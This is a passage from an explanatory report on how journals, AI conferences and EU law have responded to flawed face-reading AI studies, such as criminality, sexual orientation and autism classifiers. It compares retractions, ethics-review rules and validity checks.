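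Springer announced on 23 June that it would not publish the paper, and gave VentureBeat a fuller account two days later. The researchers had submitted the paper to a conference whose proceedings Springer was going to publish, but "at no time was this accepted for publication". The editor of the book series had decided on 16 June to reject it and told the researchers on 22 June.

If these dates are right, the letter did not cause the rejection, because the editor had decided six days before the letter's date. The criticism in May could still have influenced the decision. Springer kept the reviews confidential, so outsiders do not know what flaws, if any, the reviewers found. They also cannot check the 80 per cent figure, because the university and one of the paper's authors refused to give MIT Technology Review a copy of the paper for its article *AI researchers say scientific publishers help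 perpetuate racist algorithms* (2020).

The signatories got the rejection they wanted but no explanation of the criteria, and said they would keep pressing their other two demands. Chelsea Barabas, an MIT doctoral student who helped write the letter, told MIT Technology Review that race science keeps coming back "because publishers publish it". Springer's parent company had published a similar paper that year.

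### Hashemi and Hall's retraction

Hashemi and Hall's paper was the second article in the 2020 volume of the *Journal of Big Data*. Its retraction, a published notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper, was the fortieth article in the same volume.

In the two-sentence *Retraction Note*, Hashemi and Hall (2020) say that they "did not seek approval from their ethics committee" before a study that used human biometric data (measurements of people's bodies), and that they both agree with the retraction. They do not mention that the mugshots and the other faces came from different cameras and in different file formats, or that an arrest does not prove a crime.

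A reader who knew only the retraction notice could conclude that the 97 per cent accuracy was sound and that the researchers' only mistake was not applying to the committee. If they had applied, the committee might well have approved the project, since they used existing collections of photographs and recruited nobody. The paper would have been just as wrong, but the stated ground for retracting it would not have existed.

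Retracting a paper over missing ethical approval is practical, because an editor can establish in an afternoon whether a committee approved a study, whereas researchers can argue about a confound for years. Using people's faces without ethical oversight is also a failing, whatever the result. But the journal could have cited the confound in the notice as well, because Hashemi and Hall had already conceded in the paper that the different image sources might have affected the result.

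### The second review of Wang and Kosinski's study

Stanford's institutional review board, which checks whether the university's research protects the people it studies, gave Wang and Kosinski ethics approval. They say that more than a dozen experts in sexuality, psychology and artificial intelligence read the manuscript before they submitted it. The American Psychological Association's *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* accepted it after peer review.

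The Economist wrote about the study on 9 September 2017, before the journal had printed it, and a backlash followed. GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign complained, wrongly, that nobody had peer-reviewed the paper. They also said they had raised their concerns with the researchers and Stanford in a conference call months earlier, to no avail. Shinobu Kitayama, one of the journal's editors, then confirmed that an ethical review was under way, according to The Outline's *That study on artificially intelligent "gaydar" is now under ethical review*. He suggested its findings would take "some weeks".

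The APA finished its review about a week after The Economist's article. It examined documents from the researchers to confirm that the IRB had vetted the study properly, according to KQED's *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication*. Inside Higher Ed adds that the journal had also raised the question of who held copyright in the photographs. The study passed, and the journal published it in 2018 and has not retracted it.

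Some people saw the extra review as a threat to academic freedom, because the journal had already accepted the paper and reopened the matter only after public pressure. John K. Wilson, a scholar of academic freedom, had told Inside Higher Ed that outsiders are free to criticise research, and that the threat begins when an administration investigates or punishes researchers for it. Kosinski said that he hoped the paper was wrong but that "only replication and science can debunk it". That is a fair defence of publishing the study, since publication allowed Leuner and Dawei Wang to repeat the experiment and critics to examine the averaged faces.

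The APA's review concerned ethics, not whether the classifier had detected faces or eyeshadow. Seven years later, critics reanalysed the released data and could not reproduce the published AUCs, as *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* describes. The APA's review could not have found this problem, because finding it required running the analysis again.

The approval was narrow even as a judgement on ethics. *The study has been approved by the IRB*, by the PERVADE Team, argues that data scientists who cite such approval as a "certificate of ethical methods" misunderstand what the boards are for. Under American rules, an IRB must weigh the risks to the people in a study, but not the long-range effects of applying its findings. Stanford's board could therefore approve this study without considering the main worry about it, that a government might use the method on gay people who had never been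 part of the research.

### A preprint with no editor

Nobody could retract Wu and Zhang's paper, because no journal had published it. They posted it in November 2016 as a preprint, a manuscript that researchers make public without waiting for peer review. In May 2017 they answered their critics. The current version of the preprint has a new title and begins with that answer, followed by the original paper.

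Anyone who looks up the study therefore reads that treating convictions as the truth was "a serious oversight" before reading that the classifiers "empirically establish the validity" of inferring criminality from faces. The preprint is more informative in this respect than Hashemi and Hall's retraction notice, because it identifies a scientific flaw. But Wu and Zhang chose which flaws to admit, and no editor made them revise the paper. Its abstract still describes nearly half of the 1,856 men as convicted criminals, an error that a careful reviewer would probably have caught, since the 730 men in the criminal group make up only 39 per cent.

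Other researchers kept using the result. In 2020, three years after the reply, Hashemi and Hall wrote in the *Journal of Big Data* that Wu and Zhang had "quantitatively demonstrated" a correlation between criminality and facial features, and the journal's reviewers left the claim in.

### Two years to correct a word

*Nature Communications* published the study of trustworthiness in portraits on 22 September 2020. Eight days later its editors added a note telling readers that they were considering criticisms of the paper. The editors asked the researchers to respond to objections from readers and to some that the editors had raised themselves, and they consulted two of the original reviewers again.

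The correction appeared on 14 September 2022, almost two years after the paper. In it, Safra and colleagues acknowledge that readers had pointed out the "multiple inaccuracies in terminology". The journal has not retracted the paper and now lists it under the corrected title, *Tracking historical changes in perceived trustworthiness in Western Europe* (Safra, Chevallier and colleagues, 2020).

This was slow, but the editors dealt with the scientific objection, which the APA and the *Journal of Big Data* did not do publicly. Because of the early note, readers also knew about the dispute during those two years. The result was still a compromise, since the researchers kept their conclusion about social trust.

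### Thirty-eight publications on autism

The largest withdrawal began in autumn 2025. Springer Nature's research integrity staff were about to investigate one paper when Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, alerted them to another. The second contained "tortured phrases", odd substitutes for standard terms that can indicate machine-written text. Both papers relied on the photographs that Gerald Piosenka had downloaded from autism websites.

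The staff searched the company's other publications and found 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters that used some version of the collection. The Transmitter reported that the publisher had retracted five of them since 16 November 2025 and would retract the other 33. Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* later reported that nearly all the retractions were complete.

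Tim Kersjes, who led this work at Springer Nature, gave both scientific and ethical reasons. The collection was unreliable because nobody could confirm which children were autistic, and Piosenka had gathered the pictures without ethical approval or consent. Kersjes told The Transmitter that this "undermined the results and conclusions of the publications". Unlike Hashemi and Hall's notice, his explanation makes clear that other researchers should not use the data.

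Springer Nature also decided to remove all but one of the 38 from its website, leaving only the retraction note and details such as the title and authors. Hashemi and Hall's paper is still available there. Removing the papers stops them from spreading any pictures of the children, who never agreed to appear in them, but it also prevents other researchers from studying the mistakes, as Bowyer and colleagues did with the criminality paper.

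Other publishers responded differently to papers that used the same photographs. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) put expressions of concern on 25 articles, warning readers about them without withdrawing them. Elsevier and PLOS retracted some articles, but dozens of papers from other publishers still carried no warning when Medical Brief reported on them.

In April 2026 the Elsevier journal *Heliyon* issued an expression of concern about a 2023 paper that used an enlarged copy of the collection. *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026) reproduces the notice, which mentions children without an autism diagnosis, missing information about consent, and irrelevant references. The paper's authors replied that they had not known about the problems with the photographs. Smut Clyde, a pseudonymous blogger who writes scathingly about research fraud, thinks a warning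 is inadequate. That is hard to dispute on the question of validity, since Springer Nature had retracted dozens of papers for the same fault, and the difference shows that a paper's fate depended partly on its publisher.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Who raised the alarm | How long action took | Ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrisburg University | Critics of the announcement, then the Coalition for Critical Technology | About six weeks from the announcement to the rejection | Not disclosed | Rejected |
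| Hashemi and Hall | Not stated in the notice | Less than a year | Ethics approval | Retracted |
| Kosinski and Wang | Gay rights groups and academics | About a week after the first press report | Ethics approval and copyright | Cleared and published |
| Wu and Zhang | AI researchers and other critics online | About six months | Validity | Authors' reply added to the preprint |
| Safra and colleagues | Readers | Eight days to a warning, almost two years to a correction | Validity | Corrected |
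| Autism photographs (Springer Nature) | The publisher's staff and Guillaume Cabanac | About two months after the publisher noticed, but six years after the photographs appeared online | Consent, ethics approval and validity | 38 publications retracted |

The APA took about a week to check an ethics approval, while *Nature Communications* took two years to settle what a score meant. Six cases are too few to show that publishers generally settle ethics questions faster than questions of validity, and Springer Nature acted quickly on a question of validity once it knew about the autism photographs. But that question was unusually simple because nobody knew who the children were, so no further analysis could have verified the labels. Safra's team could defend parts of their study, and the editors had to decide which parts.

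In most of these cases, people outside the journals noticed the problem first. They included a computer scientist looking for strange phrases, gay rights campaigners, and psychologists who read an abstract closely. Public attention also seems to have mattered. The papers on autism attracted little of it, and many stood for years.

### What the reviewers missed

Reviewers could see the flaw in the dataset because Hashemi and Hall acknowledged in the manuscript that the two sets of photographs came from different sources. They also wrote that in an ideal dataset the same camera would have taken all the pictures under the same conditions. A reviewer who worked on face recognition would have known that a network can learn to identify a camera, and could have asked for a test like the one Bowyer and colleagues later ran. A criminologist would have asked why the paper called people criminals when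 the police had only arrested them.

The autism papers also spanned two fields. Many appeared in computer-science journals or conferences, where, Kersjes told MedPage Today, people may be less aware of ethical and privacy concerns than people in psychiatry or paediatrics. A specialist in neural networks can judge whether one design outperforms another on the same pictures, but may not question the labels. Dorothy Bishop, who studies children's development, saw the problem with the labels as soon as she looked at the collection.

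Attitudes to consent also differ. ID Tech's *Academic Community Split Over Ethics of Biometric Facial Recognition Research* describes a *Nature* survey in which only 40 per cent of respondents thought researchers needed informed consent from the people in a face database. Nearly 20 per cent thought researchers should be free to use any photograph they found online. If a journal chooses its reviewers from such a group, many of them will see nothing wrong with a dataset of children's faces taken from the web.

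Springer Nature automatically checks papers for plagiarism, conflicts of interest and missing clinical trial numbers, but a spokesperson told MedPage Today that these checks cannot catch a dataset like this one. Medical Brief quotes Kersjes, who works at Springer Nature, as saying that editors and peer reviewers would have to pick it up. They had at least 38 chances to do so at the company. According to the dataset's description, the pictures came from websites about autism, so any reviewer who looked it up could have seen the problem.

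Wang and Kosinski had shown their manuscript to more than a dozen experts from three relevant fields before the journal's own reviewers saw it, so a lack of experts doesn't fully explain how it passed review. Greggor Mattson complained that the journal had let them "ignore 50 years of sociological and feminist evidence". He and Andrew Gelman later wrote that people on a dating site choose their pictures to attract a partner, a point the manuscript's readers seem to have underrated. A sociologist who studies how gay people recognise one another would probably have thought of this first. Still, Wang and Kosinski had themselves discussed grooming, so their reviewers may have considered the objection and decided that the study deserved publication anyway.

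Spanton and Guest noticed that Safra's paper gave no figures to support its claim about violence. Anyone who compared the abstract with the results could have noticed this, without unusual expertise.

These cases also give a one-sided picture of peer review, because the public rarely hears about rejected papers. The public learned of Springer's rejection of the Harrisburg paper only because the university had advertised the paper. Reviewers may have stopped many similar studies that nobody outside the journals heard of.

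### Retracted papers and recycled photographs

Researchers have continued to cite Hashemi and Hall's paper since its retraction. Alshahrani and colleagues cited it in 2024 and repeated its main mistake in their own study of prisoners. A fuller retraction notice might have warned them, but it might not have helped, since they had misread even Bowyer and colleagues' long explanation of that mistake.

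Warnings about the autism photographs had little effect for years. Piosenka wrote in May 2022 that Kaggle, the website where he had shared them, had taken the collection down for violating its terms of service. He moved the files to Google Drive, and other people posted copies on Kaggle. According to Smut Clyde, one copy grew to 3,374 pictures before it too came down. In 2023 Wiley retracted two papers that had used the photographs, but it did so as part of an unrelated investigation, so the retractions did not alert other journals. *Retraction* (2023), a notice from a Frontiers journal, withdrew another paper, published in January 2022, on diagnosing autism from children's faces.

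Journals were still accepting such papers in 2025. *PLOS One* published two that year and removed both in December. After reporters from The Transmitter asked Piosenka and Google about the photographs, the copies they knew of disappeared from Kaggle. This will make new papers harder to produce, but researchers can still use copies they have already downloaded.

The same thing has happened with stroke. Smut Clyde describes a Kaggle collection of 1,024 "stroke faces", which its creator gathered from Google Images to experiment with generating pictures. It contains duplicates, celebrities, drawings, a crying baby and people labelled with other conditions, such as Bell's palsy. Many of the pictures came from a plastic surgeon's before-and-after pages. Researchers nevertheless used the collection to train programs that are supposed to recognise a stroke. *Scientific Reports*, a Springer Nature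 journal, published one of these papers in 2025 and has since added a note that its editors are looking into concerns.

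## What do conferences, journals and laws now require?

Reviewers at the main AI conferences can now flag a paper on ethical grounds, and the organisers can reject it for that reason, though they rarely do. The ethics rules deal mainly with harm, consent and privacy. Ordinary reviewers still have to judge whether a model measures what its makers claim, usually without specific instructions about photographs or labels. A paper like Hashemi and Hall's, which used existing collections of photographs and reported high accuracy, could therefore still pass review. The European Union has banned some uses of face classifiers, but the ban exempts scientific research.

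### Who flags a paper and who decides

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which review full papers as journals do. NeurIPS and ICML cover the whole field, CVPR covers computer vision, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs several conferences on language processing. FAccT specialises in the fairness and accountability of computer systems. At most of these conferences, an area chair oversees each paper's reviewers, and program chairs make the final decisions.

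| Conference | Who can flag a paper | Who decides | When ethics can sink a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Reviewers and area chairs | Program chairs, with advice from ethics reviewers | Rarely, for gross violations of its code |
| ICML 2026 | Reviewers | Program chairs | When authors leave ethical problems unaddressed |
| CVPR 2026 | Reviewers | Program chairs, with advice from an ethics committee | In exceptional cases, for grave problems |
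| ACL conferences | Reviewers and the editors who oversee them | Area and program chairs, with advice from ethics chairs | When a paper raises a substantial risk of harm |
| FAccT 2027 | Reviewers and area chairs | Program chairs | Whenever the chairs find the work ethically unsound |

Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS can comment on a flagged paper but cannot reject it. In extreme cases, the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". In a call for volunteers in May, NeurIPS (2026) described ethics review as neither disciplinary nor punitive. Authors whose papers had failed on ethical grounds received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

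The 2026 NeurIPS code of ethics comes close to naming this research in its rule that researchers should not use surveillance to predict "gender, race, sexuality, or other protected characteristics". They should also ask for consent from people whose data they use to build a dataset, or explain why that was impossible. They should not use a dataset that its creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise it. The organisers can investigate a paper after the conference and revoke its publication.

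Authors must also complete a checklist on matters such as reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. If the checklist is missing, NeurIPS rejects the paper without review, but answering "no" to a question is usually not a reason for rejection. The organisers want to reward authors for being open about the limits of their work.

ICML adapted its rules from the NeurIPS code. According to ICML's *Research Ethics*, authors should discuss risks that come directly from their methods, data or application, but need not anticipate every remote misuse of a general-purpose method. On ICML's 2026 review form, ordinary reviewers can themselves give a paper a rejecting score for "unaddressed ethical considerations".

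CVPR is more lenient. Its reviewers should report glaring violations to the chairs rather than try to settle them. Authors who use personal data need clearance from an ethics board or a clear account of how they followed ethical principles. But if they use an existing public dataset, reviewers should not penalise them for not discussing ethics approval. Reviewers also should not reject a paper merely because it does not discuss possible harm to society, since CVPR has no formal policy requiring this. The CVPR author guidelines for 2024 mention the ethics committee and reserve rejection for exceptional circumstances.

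The European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) based its 2026 guidelines on CVPR's. They list "any kind of criminal profiling" among the harmful forms of surveillance that authors should consider. If a questionable application is incidental to a new method, authors should replace it, for example by classifying birds instead of people's ethnicity. If the application is inseparable from the paper, they should ask whether its merits outweigh the harm. A paper that presents a criminality detector clearly belongs in the second category, but the guidelines require it only to discuss the harm and possible ways to reduce it.

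ACL conferences take most of their papers from ACL Rolling Review, a shared service that reviews a paper before its authors choose a conference. Ethics chairs first screen the flagged papers and send the serious cases to ethics reviewers. In 2025, under ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook*, the ethics chairs then forwarded recommendations to the program and area chairs. ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* says that ordinary reviewers should still feel free to reject a paper on ethical grounds, even though ethics committees exist.

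ACL Rolling Review also tries to limit the number of flags. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complain that reviewers give no reason for most flags. They include "criminality prediction" among the high-stakes subjects that do not automatically need a full ethics review if the authors have followed regulations and described their precautions. This is reasonable for an overworked committee, but those precautions would not reveal whether the labels meant anything.

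FAccT has the broadest rules. Under its reviewer guidance (2026), reviewers can tick a box to flag an ethical concern without having to prove the problem. The program chairs then examine the paper and can add reviewers. FAccT (2026) warns authors submitting to the 2027 conference that approval from an ethics board may not be enough. If someone raises a concern, the chairs will consider the paper's ethical soundness "just as its methodological soundness is considered", and authors cannot appeal.

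### How often papers fail

Reviewers flagged 502 of the 13,321 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2023, or 3.8 per cent, according to NeurIPS (2023). In 2022 they flagged 474 of 10,858, or 4.4 per cent. They flagged a much higher share of the papers presenting datasets or benchmarks, 11 per cent in 2023 and 25 per cent in 2022.

In the NeurIPS main track, concerns about discrimination, bias or fairness rose from 47 papers in 2022 to 122 in 2023, or from 13 to 31 per cent of flagged papers. NeurIPS reported that the rate had nearly tripled, but it seems to have divided the 2023 count by the 2022 total. The rise in share is also hard to interpret, because reviewers had to choose at least one area of concern in 2023, whereas in 2022 they chose none for about a fifth of flagged papers.

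The ACL conferences have published figures on rejections as well. The following come from ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*:

| Conference | Papers flagged | Papers given an ethics review | Rejections recorded on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 4 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 0 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 4 |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 10 |
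| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 |

The last column overstates the committees' power, because organisers sometimes counted recommendations as rejections. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), ethics reviewers for ACL 2024 recommended rejecting four papers. Authors then submitted only one of these to the conference, which rejected it. Authors also submitted seven papers with "major issues" short of a recommended rejection, and the conference accepted three of them after considering the authors' responses and senior area chairs' advice.

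Rejection figures do not count authors who improved a paper after an ethics review, or who never submitted one because they expected trouble. Most of the papers with serious problems were not put forward for ACL 2024, for example, and may have been abandoned, revised or sent elsewhere.

Checklists are also easy to complete without much thought. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined 73,922 answers and justifications from papers at EMNLP 2025, one of the ACL conferences, and found that 53 per cent of authors dismissed the potential risks or social impacts of their work. Jinnath and Zhao call this surface compliance and believe no author should do it. That standard is demanding, since a small improvement in grammar software may have no risk worth discussing. But if half of authors report no risk, reviewers cannot rely on the checklist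 to identify the papers that have one.

### What Springer Nature and the APA require

At a journal, a reviewer or an editor can raise an ethical concern, and the editor decides how to handle it. Publishers set rules that editors must apply. Springer Nature's code for book authors also covers conference proceedings, and ECCV requires its authors to follow it. Authors must state that an ethics committee approved or exempted any study of people or their data, and that the participants consented. For children, a parent or guardian must consent. Papers that break these rules can be removed from the conference and its proceedings.

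No researcher who used Gerald Piosenka's autism photographs could truthfully have made that statement about consent, because nobody knew who the children were. A reviewer who insisted on the statement would have stopped the paper without having to assess the neural network.

In August 2022, *Nature Human Behaviour*, a Springer Nature journal, published guidance on research that could harm groups of people who take no part in a study. Its editors can ask for changes to a paper that treats one human group as inherently inferior to another or undermines a group's rights and dignity. In severe cases, they can reject or retract it.

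The American Psychological Association's ethics code, as amended in 2017, has stricter rules about participants than about groups. Psychologists normally need informed consent. One exception is archival research where disclosure could not expose people to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects or reputation. Disclosing someone's sexual orientation can cause several of these harms, so Wang and Kosinski would have had trouble qualifying for this exception. But the code also allows research without consent where the law or institutional regulations permit it, and this could cover their study because their university's ethics board had approved it. The code's principles about respecting people's rights and dignity are ideals, not enforceable rules.

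### Public data and high accuracy

If Hashemi and Hall submitted their paper to CVPR under the 2026 rules, reviewers should not penalise them for failing to discuss ethics approval, because they took their mugshots and other faces from existing research collections. Yet the *Journal of Big Data* retracted the paper because they had not sought that approval. They could also leave out any discussion of harm, though a reviewer who found the paper alarming could still report it to the chairs, who might reject it.

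At NeurIPS the paper would face more obstacles. A reviewer could flag it under discrimination or under human rights, a category that includes surveillance. But criminality is not a protected characteristic like race or sexuality, so the code's clearest rule would not apply. Adding a paragraph on the danger of false accusations might satisfy the chairs, but the two sets of photographs would still have come from different sources.

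The rules on consent would have affected the autism papers most. Kaggle took down Piosenka's collection in 2022. NeurIPS forbids most uses of datasets that their creators have withdrawn, but this rule may not cover the collection because Kaggle removed it, not Piosenka. FAccT asks reviewers to look for retracted datasets and "unethically collected datasets", and the second category would cover the collection even while it was online. But authors at CVPR could have treated it as an existing public dataset and left out the discussion of consent.

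Wang and Kosinski's study fits the rules on harm better than any other case. The NeurIPS code mentions predicting sexuality, and ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* includes a sample review of an imaginary system that would "out" gay and transgender people. The reviewer objects that the system could expose people who have kept their identity private and wrongly identify others. The reviewer sees no way to avoid these harms and says the best the authors can do is promise not to release their model, data and code.

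That remedy would have hidden a discrepancy in the real case. Wang and Kosinski released an anonymised version of their data, and critics who used it could not reproduce the published AUCs. If the team had kept everything secret, the paper would still have appeared, but no outsider could have found the problem. Giving the data to a few independent researchers under strict conditions would reduce the danger while still allowing a check.

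Rules about harm would hardly have applied to the study of trustworthiness in portraits, because most of the sitters were long dead and nobody proposed to use the scores on job applicants. Safra's team had to correct the paper because they had confused how trustworthy people looked with how much people trusted one another. On the NeurIPS checklist, authors answer whether their main claims accurately reflect what the paper contributes. That question is more useful here, and it might have prompted the team to remove the unsupported claim about violence.

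None of these rules would have stopped Wu and Zhang from posting their preprint, because conferences control only what they publish or present.

### Where the rules deal with validity

Conferences ask reviewers to judge whether papers are scientifically sound. ICML reviewers, for example, must consider whether the experiments are well designed and whether the evidence supports the claims. A good reviewer could reject Hashemi and Hall's paper on those grounds alone. But the instructions cover every kind of machine learning, so they don't prompt reviewers to check whether photos with different labels were taken with different cameras, or whether an arrest is a good proxy for criminality. The reviewers who approved the published papers presumably had to judge soundness too.

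ACL conferences separate ethics review from scientific review, which could make such mistakes harder to catch. ACL Rolling Review tells ethics reviewers that their review is "not a scientific review" and that they need not comment on experimental design, which saves them from repeating the scientific reviewers' work. But an ethics reviewer with a background in criminology may be the only person to notice that a paper's labels come from biased arrests. The guidelines allow comments on biased data, so this reviewer could raise the problem as unfairness, though it is also a reason to doubt the result.

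Harm is hard to assess without considering validity. The main worry about a criminality detector would be surveillance if it worked and false accusations if it did not. A reviewer who does not know whether it works can only ask for a discussion of both risks.

NeurIPS comes closest to checking validity directly in its track for evaluations and datasets. Under the 2026 guidelines, reviewers in that track must verify that authors explain which claims a dataset can support, under what assumptions, and with what limitations. Someone presenting a collection of mugshots would have to explain why photographs of arrested people support claims about criminals. But a researcher who trains a new classifier on an old collection would normally submit to the main track, where this instruction does not apply. The main review form lists "data quality and representativeness" as a possible ethical concern,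 so a reviewer could at least raise the problem.

### The dispute over refusing such work

In their 2022 law review article *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson argue for banning the technology, which they define as software that infers or ranks people's character, capabilities, protected status or future prospects from their bodies or behaviour. They want American lawmakers to declare it unfair and deceptive in itself, ban it through biometric privacy laws, and keep it out of places open to the public.

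*Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* contends that the statistical methods behind machine learning "fail when applied to extrapolating subjective human characteristics from physical features", in a passage quoted by *Teaching students to stay away from Physiognomic AI*, a blog post by a university teacher of statistical theory. If the inference itself is unsound, better data, fairer error rates or more careful use would not help. Stark and Hutson also complain that developers borrow support from other sciences while ignoring the disagreements there. Emotion-recognition software, for example, often relies on the theory of basic emotions, which psychologists still dispute.

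The blog post also repeats their comparison with Lorenzo Niles Fowler, a phrenologist who promised teachers more success if they used phrenology to learn their pupils' mental capacities. Its author sees a parallel in the promotion of machine learning for individual learning plans, but grants that individual teaching may be good. The post proposes teaching engineering students to ask whether a question is worth answering with these methods, which is a milder remedy than a ban.

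Kosinski and colleagues predicted people's politics slightly better than chance from photographs taken under laboratory conditions, so it is too strong to say that the methods fail if that means they find nothing. But Stark and Hutson can oppose these products without claiming that, because a model that ranks two people correctly 57 per cent of the time is a poor reason to refuse anyone a job.

Their proposals also concern products and practices more than publications. Someone could support a ban on selling criminality detectors and still want journals to publish research on them. The Coalition for Critical Technology went further and asked publishers to refuse all research that predicts criminality from criminal justice statistics.

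A blanket refusal could hide real dangers, as Kosinski argues when he presents his work as a warning about privacy. It could also block refutations. Bowyer and colleagues had to build a criminality classifier to make their case, and Datta and colleagues had to prompt AI models for stereotyped faces. A rule against the subject would have to exempt such studies, and editors would then have to judge each researcher's intent. NeurIPS makes a similar exception for audits of withdrawn datasets.

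Opponents of refusal also fear that editors will judge science by their own politics. When *Nature Human Behaviour* published its guidance, the psychologist Steven Pinker accused the journal of enforcing a political creed and said he would no longer review for it. Words such as "dignity" do leave editors a lot of discretion. ACL advises ethics reviewers to assess papers from other countries, in case their own institutions or governments try to influence them. ACL Rolling Review also tells them to apply its code of ethics rather than national laws. This matters for research on sexual orientation, since being gay is a crime in some countries.

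The strength of this objection depends on why an editor refuses a paper. To decide that a true finding is too dangerous to publish, an editor has to predict how people will use it, and reasonable editors will disagree. No prediction is needed to reject a paper because its photos of criminals and non-criminals came from different cameras. Editors could have rejected most of the criminality papers on that ground, whatever they thought about policing. Research on sexual orientation is harder to judge, because classifiers do find information in dating pictures and some governments could use it to persecute people. For that research, controlled access to the model and data seems more useful than either unrestricted release or refusal.

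### What the EU has banned

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act lists prohibited practices. ICML reminds authors of them and makes authors responsible for complying. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and remain in force. Companies that violate them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Four of the bans are particularly relevant to reading faces:

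| Prohibited practice | Main limits on the ban |
|---|---|
| Predicting whether someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits | Applies only if the prediction rests solely on these |
| Using biometric data to work out someone's sexual orientation or sex life, race, religion or philosophy, politics, or membership of a trade union | Does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets |
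| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allows medical and safety uses |
| Building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV | Does not cover every collection of faces |

ICML's summary leaves out the word "solely" from the ban on predicting crime, which makes the ban look broader than it is. Police can still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts. But a European police force that used software like Harrisburg University's to predict crimes from faces alone would probably break the law.

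The EU's AI Act prohibits companies from selling a program that identifies individual people as gay or conservative from their photographs. The ban applies whether the program relies on bone structure or glasses, and whether or not it works. Lawmakers did consider validity when they banned emotion recognition at work and in schools. In the Act's introduction, they cite serious concerns about the technology's scientific basis, including how much expressions vary.

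The Act does not list personality or trustworthiness among the traits that nobody may infer from biometric data. A separate ban on social scoring covers personality characteristics, but only when the score leads to treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the setting the data came from. An employer who used something like the Photo Big 5 might therefore avoid both bans, although the Act classes recruitment AI as high-risk and sets further requirements for it. Lie detectors at borders, like the one in the iBorderCtrl trial, are also high-risk under the Act.

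The Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Wang and Kosinski could therefore probably repeat their study in Europe without violating Article 5, though they would still have to follow data protection law. For the same reason, ICML's requirement to obey the Act would stop few academic papers on reading faces.

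The exemption depends on how people use a model, which can change after publication. If researchers release a classifier of sexual orientation and a company builds it into a dating app, the company cannot rely on the original scientific purpose. A government outside the EU could use the same model at home without breaking European law.

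## Which checks would have caught these errors?

Reviewers could have caught the errors in the worst of these papers without running any code, by asking who had assigned the labels and whether photographs with different labels came from different places. The studies of sexual orientation, personality and politics mostly do better on both questions. Finding out what their models measured requires further tests, such as trying to get the same result from only the background of the picture. Many of these checks come from psychology and education, where researchers have long had to show that a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

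### Accuracy treated as proof

According to Andrews and colleagues, the studies make the same mistake in reasoning. The researchers train an accurate classifier and treat its accuracy as proof of a causal explanation that they have not tested and often have not stated. Kachur and colleagues, for example, wrote that their modest success confirmed a relationship between personality and appearance, and mentioned "a potential biological basis". In their preprint, Wang and Kosinski called their result "strong support" for the prenatal hormone theory, but the wording became "consistent with" after the journal's editors intervened.

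Some of these researchers did state a hypothesis. Wu and Zhang wrote that poor results would refute the idea of reading character from faces. Their mistake was to assume that good results would confirm it. Bayes' rule shows why they would not:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the hypothesis is true) / P(result if it is false)

A useful check is one that a model would probably fail if the hypothesis were false. Suppose a network has a 95 per cent chance of telling photographs of criminals from photographs of other people if criminals have distinctive faces. Suppose it has the same chance if they don't, because police files and company websites contain different kinds of picture. The ratio of the two chances is then 1, so even a very accurate network leaves the odds that criminals have distinctive faces unchanged.

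In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) blames a "theory-free ideal", the belief that an algorithm with enough data can make discoveries without assumptions about the subject. A 2019 report by Britain's Royal Society and Alan Turing Institute described the standard method as looking for patterns "without taking into account anything about where the data came from", but where the data came from was the most important information about Hashemi and Hall's mugshots.

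Andrews also argues that nobody can work without assumptions. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method predicts new cases better than any other when averaged over every pattern the data could follow. A method works only if its built-in assumptions suit the data.

### When prediction is enough

People can use a prediction without knowing why it works. Someone who sees a barometer fall can take an umbrella without any theory of the atmosphere. The philosophers Srećković, Berber and Filipović, whom Andrews criticises, see machine learning in a similar way. They argue that its users predict new observations with models built from data rather than from theories about causes.

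Andrews answers with the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Its makers gave it information about how related proteins had evolved, and penalised it during training for predicting shapes that violated the geometry of chemical bonds. They then tested its predictions against structures determined by experiment. The makers therefore needed a great deal of theory, but a biologist who only wants to know a protein's shape can use the prediction without understanding that theory, because the tests show how far to trust it.

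Prediction without theory is good enough when the label is the outcome people care about, the test resembles the conditions of use, and nobody draws conclusions about causes. The cancer survival model comes close to meeting these conditions. The same reasoning supports Kosinski's warning about privacy, but not the hormone theory.

The Photo Big 5 needs different evidence for different uses. According to the abstract reproduced by Marginal Revolution, its "incremental predictive power", meaning what it adds to other predictors, is comparable to that of grades and test scores. An economist could use this result without knowing what the photo-based scores measure. An employer who rejected someone for low "conscientiousness" would be judging that person's character, and would need evidence that the score measured that trait.

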